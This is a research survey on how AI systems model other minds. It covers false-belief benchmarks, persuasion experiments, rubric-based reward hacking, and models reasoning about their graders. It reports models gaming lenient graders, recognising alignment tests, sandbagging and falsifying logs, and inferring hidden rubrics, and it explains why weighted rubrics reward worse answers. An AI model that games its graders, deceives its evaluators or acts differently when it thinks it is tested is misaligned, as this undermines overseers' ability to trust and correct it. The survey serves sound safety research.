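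A program can also contain something that works like a belief. "Murat goes to the drawer" and "Murat goes to where he last saw the chocolate" make the same prediction in the ordinary false-belief test, where the chocolate is moved while he is away. Only the second program has to keep track of what Murat has seen, so only it predicts that he will go somewhere else if he sees through a window that the chocolate has been moved. Jha and colleagues point out that if beliefs are dispositions to act, predicting how an agent's internal states change is equivalent to inferring its beliefs, but they tested only predictions of actions.

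ToMnet comes closest to this standard, because its predictions depended on what each agent could probably see. The Overcooked experiments show that agents can adapt to a partner, but they don't test whether the agents would change their predictions if only the partner's knowledge changed.

### From partners to evaluators

Game-playing agents get much more information about their partners than most systems get about evaluators. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, a partner chooses one of six actions at each of 400 steps. Those choices could convey up to about 1,000 bits, while Maria's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. A partner in Overcooked would also see Maria walk towards the onions, while a language model usually can't see whether she opened a citation or only read its title.

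The goal is also clear in Overcooked, where both cooks know that a soup is worth 20 points. An agent that sees the other cook walk away from the pot can try to infer what that person believes or how they plan to make the soup. An agent modelling a human evaluator is also uncertain about the evaluator's goal.

Most of the methods above infer stable traits in a partner, so they can miss changes in the evaluator's criteria, such as the teacher's new marking scheme. LOLA allows for change, but it models a small step towards a higher known return, which doesn't describe a teacher who rewrote her rules because she had learned something about her students.

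The failures with unfamiliar partners apply more directly to human evaluation. Like the human model in Overcooked, a reward model imitates people from a limited set of examples. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the mistakes such a model makes in unfamiliar situations. A system that trains with one grader could also pick up habits that work only with that grader, like the hints in Hanabi. Training with several graders may not make the system model them, because it might find a single style that does fairly well with all of them. Developers could adapt the swap test by changing the grader partway through a task without announcing it. If the work then suited the new grader less well than work done for that grader from the start, the system had probably adapted to the first grader. Developers would still need to vary what a grader knew to find out whether the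 system was tracking the grader's beliefs.

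## How well do language models track other people's beliefs?

Language models learn mostly from text, much of which describes what people know, want and get wrong, so researchers can test them with the stories that psychologists use with children. The best models now answer most questions about these stories correctly. Some of them can report what a person believes but still fail to use that information when they act, and they have had more trouble finding out what the person believes.

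### From false-belief stories to harder tests

In one of the best-known early studies, Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty false-belief stories. The stories were new, so models couldn't have memorised the answers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Ullman showed that such successes could be fragile. In one familiar story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed after changes like this one. It could have passed the originals by learning that characters in these stories are usually wrong, without tracking what they could see.

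Researchers responded with broader and harder tests. ExploreToM (2024) used a program to search for stories about who saw what that models would get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored just above chance on these stories. Because the stories were selected to be difficult, the scores don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary ones. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 models with downloadable weights, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters could know.

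### What newer models get right

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. To see how much this helps, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on classic stories and on new ones based on Ullman's changes. All four solved every ordinary false-belief story. On second-order stories, about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok 3 mini made a mistake. The models explained lies, jokes and misunderstandings perfectly and had a little trouble with sarcasm and double bluffs.

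Language models no longer make most of the errors that Ullman found. Claude scored 100% on eight questions about containers with misleading labels, but only 69% with its reasoning switched off. The other three models scored 81 to 88%. In one story, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, and corrected itself only after a follow-up question.

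Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But a flower on top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would immediately see that it was gone. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. The case is debatable, since Adu might well glance at the chest first. Each kind of change had only two questions, so the scores are rough.

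In a much larger comparison, *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 11,117 questions from nine existing tests. GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) scored 70.9% on average, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), which scored 71.6%. The newer model did better on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs with fifteen possible answers, scoring 64.9% against the older model's 55.8%. The models only had to return the label of an option, which may have given them little room to reason, and Claude's results without reasoning suggest that this matters. Chung and colleagues also removed fifty faulty questions because the stories left out the event that the correct answer depended on.

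A model can also do well on such questions by recognising a familiar type of story. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game instead. Two players, both run by the same model, each have a profession. They see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "saucepan", "spade", "herb" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

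- If both know the other's profession, they should pick "herb", which suits both.
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, they should pick "spade". The gardener can't allow for a profession they don't know, but the chef can.
- If neither knows, they should pick "time", the only word that has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. The other thirteen models were smaller or lighter, and most coordinated as expected in only 20 to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. They often treated private knowledge as shared. For example, a model playing a chef might pick "saucepan" even though the gardener has no reason to.

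### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A language model can predict another agent's behaviour correctly and still respond badly. For example, it might predict that its opponent will play rock again and then play scissors. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to what they do. They had language models play simple games with very simple partners and found that models could predict their partners well but respond poorly, or the other way round.

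We usually expect people to act on what they know about others' beliefs. If a student knows that the teacher is suspicious of long quotations, we expect the student to use fewer of them. *DialToM* (2026), which builds on Riemer and colleagues' distinction, points out that we cannot assume the same consistency in a language model. A model's answers to questions about someone's beliefs may therefore poorly predict how it will behave towards that person.

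*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures both abilities on the same tasks. Several agents work in a simulated house, each confined to certain rooms, with private information and a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may have to open a fridge and make sure a teammate elsewhere knows it is open. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what the others know. The benchmark includes only tasks that agents could complete when they all had the private information, so failures were unlikely to come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

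The table gives average scores for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions on standard tasks | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

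On the hard tasks, the models answered many questions about their partners' knowledge but almost never completed them. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to problems with sharing information. In one, the only agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners after they had put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent used its first message on a partner it couldn't reach.

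Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts. This adds little to the averages, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000. The way the tasks were made may also have widened the gap between models' scores on the tasks and on the questions. A program wrote the tasks from examples, and for the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that current models had failed. This favours tasks that models can't finish, but not questions they can't answer. On the standard tasks, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions.

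Other results suggest that the best models can adapt to a partner. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's behaviour and adjusted to it. GPT-5, playing the employee, earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors, it changed its depth of reasoning to suit opponents who reasoned at different depths, and it did better than people. Mu and colleagues had to add a procedure to an older model to get this kind of adaptation.

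Sohail and colleagues also had weaker models predict the employer's move, and used the prediction to choose the best reply. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, but Gemini did worse than chance, so the gains don't show that both models already had a good picture of their opponent and only needed a reminder to use it. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Some of the gain may therefore have come from being harder for the employer to predict.

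### How a model keeps track of a belief

A model could pass these tests in different ways, so some researchers study its internal computations. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. A process called attention lets later tokens retrieve information from earlier ones.

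Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who used simple *probes* to read the beliefs of different agents from a model's activations. A probe of this kind might estimate the probability that a character believes a statement as

$$P(\text{believes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also changed the activations, and this substantially changed how well the model did on theory-of-mind tasks.

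Prakash and colleagues worked out how a model retrieves a belief, mainly in Llama 3 70B. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does, and neither container is transparent. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

1. It labels each person, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
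2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second person" and "second container" as an address, together with the label "second drink". It does the same for the beer.
3. When it reaches the question about Carla and the cup, it carries their two labels to the end of the prompt. Attention looks back for the matching address and retrieves "second drink".
4. It looks back again, this time for the word with the label "second drink", and retrieves "coffee".

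Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. To test this account, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied activations from the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that stage, the activations held only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. This result would be hard to explain if the model simply remembered that Carla goes with coffee.

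Another lookback handles what people can see. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", unless the prompt adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, in which case it should answer "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model assigns a label to the sentence saying Bob can observe Carla, then uses that label when processing the question to retrieve information about her. They copied activations from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't, to test whether the model would answer as if he could. It did when they copied the sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23, or the question's activations after layer 31. Between these ranges, they had to copy both, as expected if the model was matching a label at the sentence with one at the question. What exactly it retrieves about Carla remains unclear.

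These experiments used eighty examples at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly. The prompts also stated who could see whom, but a system writing for an evaluator like Maria would have to infer this.

Models may also use this mechanism for representations other than beliefs, such as photographs. Suppose someone photographs the chocolate in the drawer, and then Ayla moves it to the toy box. The photograph is now out of date, like Murat's belief. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared false-belief stories with cases like the photograph, mainly in Qwen 2.5 14B. They found that components in the middle layers detect when any representation differs from the current state of the world, and later components retrieve the answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value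 slot* similarly describes facts, beliefs and beliefs about beliefs as sharing the same storage.

A general mechanism can still help predict people, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also have computations specific to beliefs. But unlike photographs, people can draw conclusions from what they see, doubt it, or go and check, which matters when modelling an evaluator.

### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

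The false-belief stories all give the model the facts it needs, so it only has to answer. MindGames, a test of planning theory of mind, requires the model to find out what someone knows and wants and then change that person's choice. Moore, Cooper and colleagues gave this test to people and to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026).

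A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, such as policies on AI. Each proposal affects three things, for example safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader may reveal any of the effects but can't succeed by revealing them all.

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally, and scores each option by adding 1 for every increase it knows about and subtracting 1 for every decrease it knows about. The persuader wants the target to choose A. The only effects the target doesn't know are that A increases speed, C decreases safety, and B increases both speed and trust.

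| Proposal | Score at first | After learning about A and C | After learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the target prefers C. The persuader has to reveal the facts about A and C but not B. In the real games, the target might like, dislike or not care about each effect, so the useful facts varied from game to game.

A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds. If it draws one of the nine facts $n$ times, with repeats allowed, its chance of success is

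$$P=\Big(\frac79\Big)^n\Big[1-2\Big(\frac67\Big)^n+\Big(\frac57\Big)^n\Big].$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the plan, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. The result is highest at $n=6$, at about 7.5%.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the *revealed* condition, but had to ask in the *hidden* condition. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. It always chose the proposal with the highest score, and kept its earlier choice if two were tied. People then replaced the program as targets, first with values the researchers assigned and later with their own.

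| Target | Persuader | Success when hidden | Success when revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

With the rational program, o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. People did about equally well in both conditions. These human results came from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which had already found that an earlier model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern as o3.

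The conversations help explain the difference. In the hidden condition, people asked the program an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. Revealing five different facts at random would succeed 8% of the time, close to o3's 6%. Revealing two at random would succeed only 3% of the time, and three 6%, so people must have chosen theirs with some care.

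Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to choices, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. The revealed condition makes this less clear, because to succeed there o3 had to work out which facts would change the target's choice and which would spoil the plan, and it did this three times as often as people. It may have understood how the target would decide but been bad at getting the information it needed and waiting until it had enough. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3's failure could also reflect limits in planning or memory, trouble with an uncooperative partner, or errors by the language model that sorted messages into questions and disclosures. They also warn that beating the chance baseline doesn't rule out simple strategies.

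### Persuasion without a model of the listener

When the targets were people with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition but still succeeded in 51% of games. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%, although the difference was not significant ($p=0.103$). When the target's mental state was revealed, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders with both kinds of human target.

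For each of these conversations, Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational program would have chosen after the same disclosures. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it would have picked the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the persuasion therefore depended on something that wouldn't have worked on the program.

One explanation is that people are more cooperative than the program. In the example above, if the persuader tells the target only that A increases speed, A and C tie at 1. The program stays with C, but a person may go along with the persuader because A is just as good for them. People also volunteer information about what they value, for example by asking which plan is best for the environment.

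With assigned values, the targets made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, an equally good choice in another 20%, and a better choice for themselves in the remaining 19%, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

A persuader can also change what someone values. In one conversation with a person acting on their own values, o3 argued that strict safety controls often hide problems. This argument could weaken the person's preference for safety even if o3 didn't know how strong that preference was. Familiar arguments and large amounts of information may also work without such knowledge, since many listeners respond to them whatever they already believe. Human persuaders used shortcuts too, asking far fewer questions when the target was a person, which suggests that people who can model a listener carefully often don't.

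The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. The program took part in about 200 games per condition, but the experiments with people had between 18 and 62 after exclusions. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 games with people's own values because the target's first choice didn't fit those values. The 94% success rate comes from only 18 games. The values that the researchers inferred from a short survey may also have been wrong.

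Successful persuasion is therefore weak evidence that a model understands its listener. Someone who saw only that o3 convinced half of its human targets might credit it with a skill that it didn't show against the program. (Working out how a grader awards points raises a similar problem, because a model may do it by investigation or by habit.)

### Bringing about beliefs by acting

People also change one another's beliefs without arguing, by controlling what others see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapts ExploreToM to test this ability. In the new test, NCP-ExploreToM, the model gets a goal such as "Murat believes the chocolate is in the drawer, but it is in the toy box". It can move people between rooms, and it can move objects or change their state. For this goal, it could bring Murat into the kitchen, put the chocolate in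 the drawer, send him out, and then move the chocolate to the toy box.

Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once. The model then has to plan its actions so that producing one belief doesn't undo another. Slater and colleagues used 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks in all. They also turned each task into a story in which the goal had already been reached and asked the model about everyone's beliefs, so they could compare how well it answered with how well it acted on the same material.

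The table shows the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question correctly.

| Model | Answered questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

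Riemer and colleagues' objection fits the three models in the middle, which were much better at describing beliefs than at producing them, but not GPT-5, which did about equally well at both. GPT-5 failed the questions on 102 tasks but still succeeded at acting in 74 of them, so a wrong answer about a belief didn't reliably predict that it would fail to bring that belief about. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

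Forty people each did fifteen of the tasks, using a click-and-drag interface. On false beliefs, they did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. They were more consistent across settings than GPT-5, which may mean that GPT-5 relies more on the wording of the task. All of them had passed two simple screening tasks, so they may have been better at the tasks than the average person. But they may also have had less reason to try hard than someone with a real stake in the outcome.

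False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones, for both people and models. To give Murat a true belief, the model has to make sure he sees what happens, and to give him a false one, it also has to hide something from him. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety because honest influence may be easier for models than deception. The reassurance is limited, since the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. The test also measures only whether a model can create a false belief when told to, not whether it would choose to.

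The simulated people were also easy to manage, because they went wherever the model sent them, did nothing else, and didn't consider why it had sent them. The model controlled what they saw, so it could work out their beliefs without asking. This makes the task closer to the revealed condition of MindGames than to the hidden one, where o3 failed. Neither o3 nor GPT-5 took both tests, so the gap between 6% and about 80% reflects differences in both the models and the tasks. An evaluator like Maria is a harder case than Murat, because a system that writes for her usually has to guess what she already knows and can't control what she checks.

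## Can a model work out how it is being scored?

Automated graders are usually easier to predict than people. Many apply a written checklist to every answer, and a model trained against such a grader gets thousands of scores to learn from. But high scores don't prove that the model has worked out what is on the checklist, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the model can tell why they scored well.

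### How a worse answer gets a higher score

In its basic form, a rubric's reward is a weighted sum of the answer's scores on each criterion, which are often just 1 or 0 (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. One answer tells them in two sentences to take the baby to hospital now. Another spends two pages on thermometers, fluids and clothing, and ends by suggesting they call a doctor if they are worried.

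| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **4** | **6** |

A careful reader would prefer the short answer because it contains the one thing the parent needs to know, but the long answer gets two more points. A lenient grader might accept the long answer's last line as advice to get urgent care and give it all ten points. Raising the first criterion's weight to 7 would put the short answer ahead, but adding a few more easy criteria would put the long answer back in front.

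### Lenient graders and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured both the grader's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. They compared the grader's verdicts with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field.

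Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

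By the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no one on the panel could find in the answers. The model trained with that grader reached its highest score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, at step 200, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

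The graders made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They counted a requirement as met when the answer met only part of it, only implied it, or only addressed the same general topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things,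 with only 9% for getting facts right or leaving things out.

### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding up rubric points. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the crucial point by covering easier ones. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each question and resembled the training rubrics. The other, written by physicians, covered points such as whether an answer clearly stated an emergency referral. Training raised the score on the first set from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

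One remedy is to group the criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the three fever criteria form one group, the long answer gets all ten points if it includes the urgent advice and none if it doesn't.

This changes what is worth learning. Suppose a model gives the urgent advice 20% of the time and each of the other two pieces of advice 50% of the time, independently. In a weighted sum, making the thermometer advice ten percentage points more common adds 0.3 to the expected reward, and doing the same for the urgent advice adds 0.4. In the group, the gains are

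$$10\times0.1\times0.2\times0.5=0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times0.1\times0.5\times0.5=0.25,$$

so the urgent advice is now worth two and a half times as much as the thermometer advice.

The study tried this and several other changes:

| Training reward | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
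| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A failure clause cancels a group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. None of the changed rewards restored the score on the physicians' criteria to its starting level. Because the groups' points are still added together, extra material still earns points. The model trained with failure clauses wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3, but its score on a medical exam fell.

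On comparable criteria for other subjects, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while both rewriting and regrouping them recovered 7.5.

Both studies used language models as judges. In the second, physicians wrote one set of criteria but didn't read the answers. In the first, the panel of models agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models could still overlook the same things when judging whole answers.

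### A model of the rubric, or a habit?

The trained models wrote their answers without seeing the rubrics, and selection for higher-scoring answers is enough to explain what they learned. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what the reward favoured by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on this reward will therefore make a model name extra items more often, even if it doesn't know that a checklist exists.

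The graders' mistakes in the first study fit this explanation, because the mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. If the model had discovered a particular weakness in its grader, it would probably have concentrated on it, and one kind of mistake would have become more common.

Another measurement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to asking what the model had absorbed. The researchers showed the model the rubric, collected the answers it wrote, and calculated how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. For an answer $o$ to question $x$ with rubric $C$, the gap per token is

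$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|o|}\big[\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)\big],$$

averaged over many answers. A value near zero means that the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. With the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until training ended. With the weaker one, it stopped closing partway through and in some cases widened again, while the training grader's scores went on rising. The gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel.

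The closing gap shows that the model's ordinary answers had come to resemble answers written to fit the rubric, but this could still be habit. A student who always includes dates because dates have earned marks may write the same essay as one who has read the marking scheme. A teacher could tell the two apart by announcing that dates no longer count. Neither study tried the equivalent test of telling the trained model that the scoring had changed and checking whether its answers changed without more training.

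### Guesses that models write down

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes mention a grader. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied such reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In the paper, it means a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task description doesn't explain, such as whether hidden tests will run on its code.

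The study followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. This stage included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a reason not to. But when the researchers ran such tests on successive versions of the model, the share of responses in which it wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, which were hard engineering problems. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

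When the researchers asked the model directly, it was not significantly better than before at telling tests from real use. It may only have become more inclined to think about tests.

A model that writes more will mention most things more often, so the researchers checked the length of its reasoning. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

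The researchers also varied the incentives. In one version, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that a score *above* a certain threshold would block its deployment. It wrote more and more about being evaluated during training. In a second version, a score *below* the same threshold would block deployment, and there was no such increase. The model had information that it was in an evaluation in both versions, so a general habit of mentioning evaluations can't explain the difference.

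Reasoning more about the grader didn't make the model right about it. In one test, the model had to fill in a private survey about possible upgrades and then give a copy to a safety review board. During training, it considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended at about the same level as it started. OpenAI notes that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when it actually rewards refusing dangerous ones. The model was also vague about who was testing it. Across five alignment tests, it mentioned "Redwood", apparently after the research organisation Redwood Research, more often than OpenAI, and used the name loosely for things related to evaluation, deception or alignment.

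Safety training had very different effects on different tests:

| Alignment test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the large drop in the log test meant that the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or that it had stopped writing its guesses down.

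Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Automated flagging followed by manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. The Codex conversations came from inside the company, and the two samples involved different models and units, so the rates aren't comparable. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. The alignment tests gave models much more reason to think about oversight than most conversations do, which may explain a lot of the difference between the tests and ordinary use. Both figures miss any guesses the models didn't write down.

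### Guesses that models don't write down

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes both written and unwritten guesses about grading. Early in training, the model sometimes reasoned about a grader in computer tasks that didn't mention one. In one task, it had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, with instructions that a certain hashtag belonged in the signature and not in the post. The model considered whether to add the signature itself, then inferred from the instructions what the grader would probably look for: a promotional code, a link and no hashtags. This is much closer to modelling a rubric than anything in the rubric studies, because the model wrote out a list of likely criteria and used it to decide what to do. The task contained clues that it wasn't ordinary work, such as very detailed instructions and a bare computer with one usable program.

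In another task, the user wanted something to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be running behind instead of asking the user what they meant. Anthropic worried that the model was prioritizing appearing successful over actually succeeding, but found no clear cases of such written reasoning in the finished model.

To look for guesses about scoring that the model hadn't written down, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from its reinforcement learning. It recorded the activations at fifty random tokens in each episode and used a *natural language autoencoder* to translate them into short descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether each description was about a grader or a rubric. About 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5%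 of all episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading, the model seemed to adapt to the grader at the expense of the task's real aim.

The 5% could be too low, since fifty tokens are a small part of a long episode. It could also be too high. If one description is enough to flag an episode, and the method wrongly flags just one description in a thousand, then it will flag

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx4.9\%$$

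of episodes with no grader awareness in them at all. Anthropic says that earlier experiments give it some confidence that the signs are real, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. It also notes that the figure is an average over training and may not describe the released model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a broader concern about that assessment: many of its judges came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

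The evidence on later models is mixed. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes and exploitation in about 6%. These figures cover only coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, so they can't show that awareness has risen since Opus 4.8. In that card, Anthropic warns that the translated descriptions can be wrong. Even an accurate description may show only that the model associates its situation with graders, not that it is reasoning about one.

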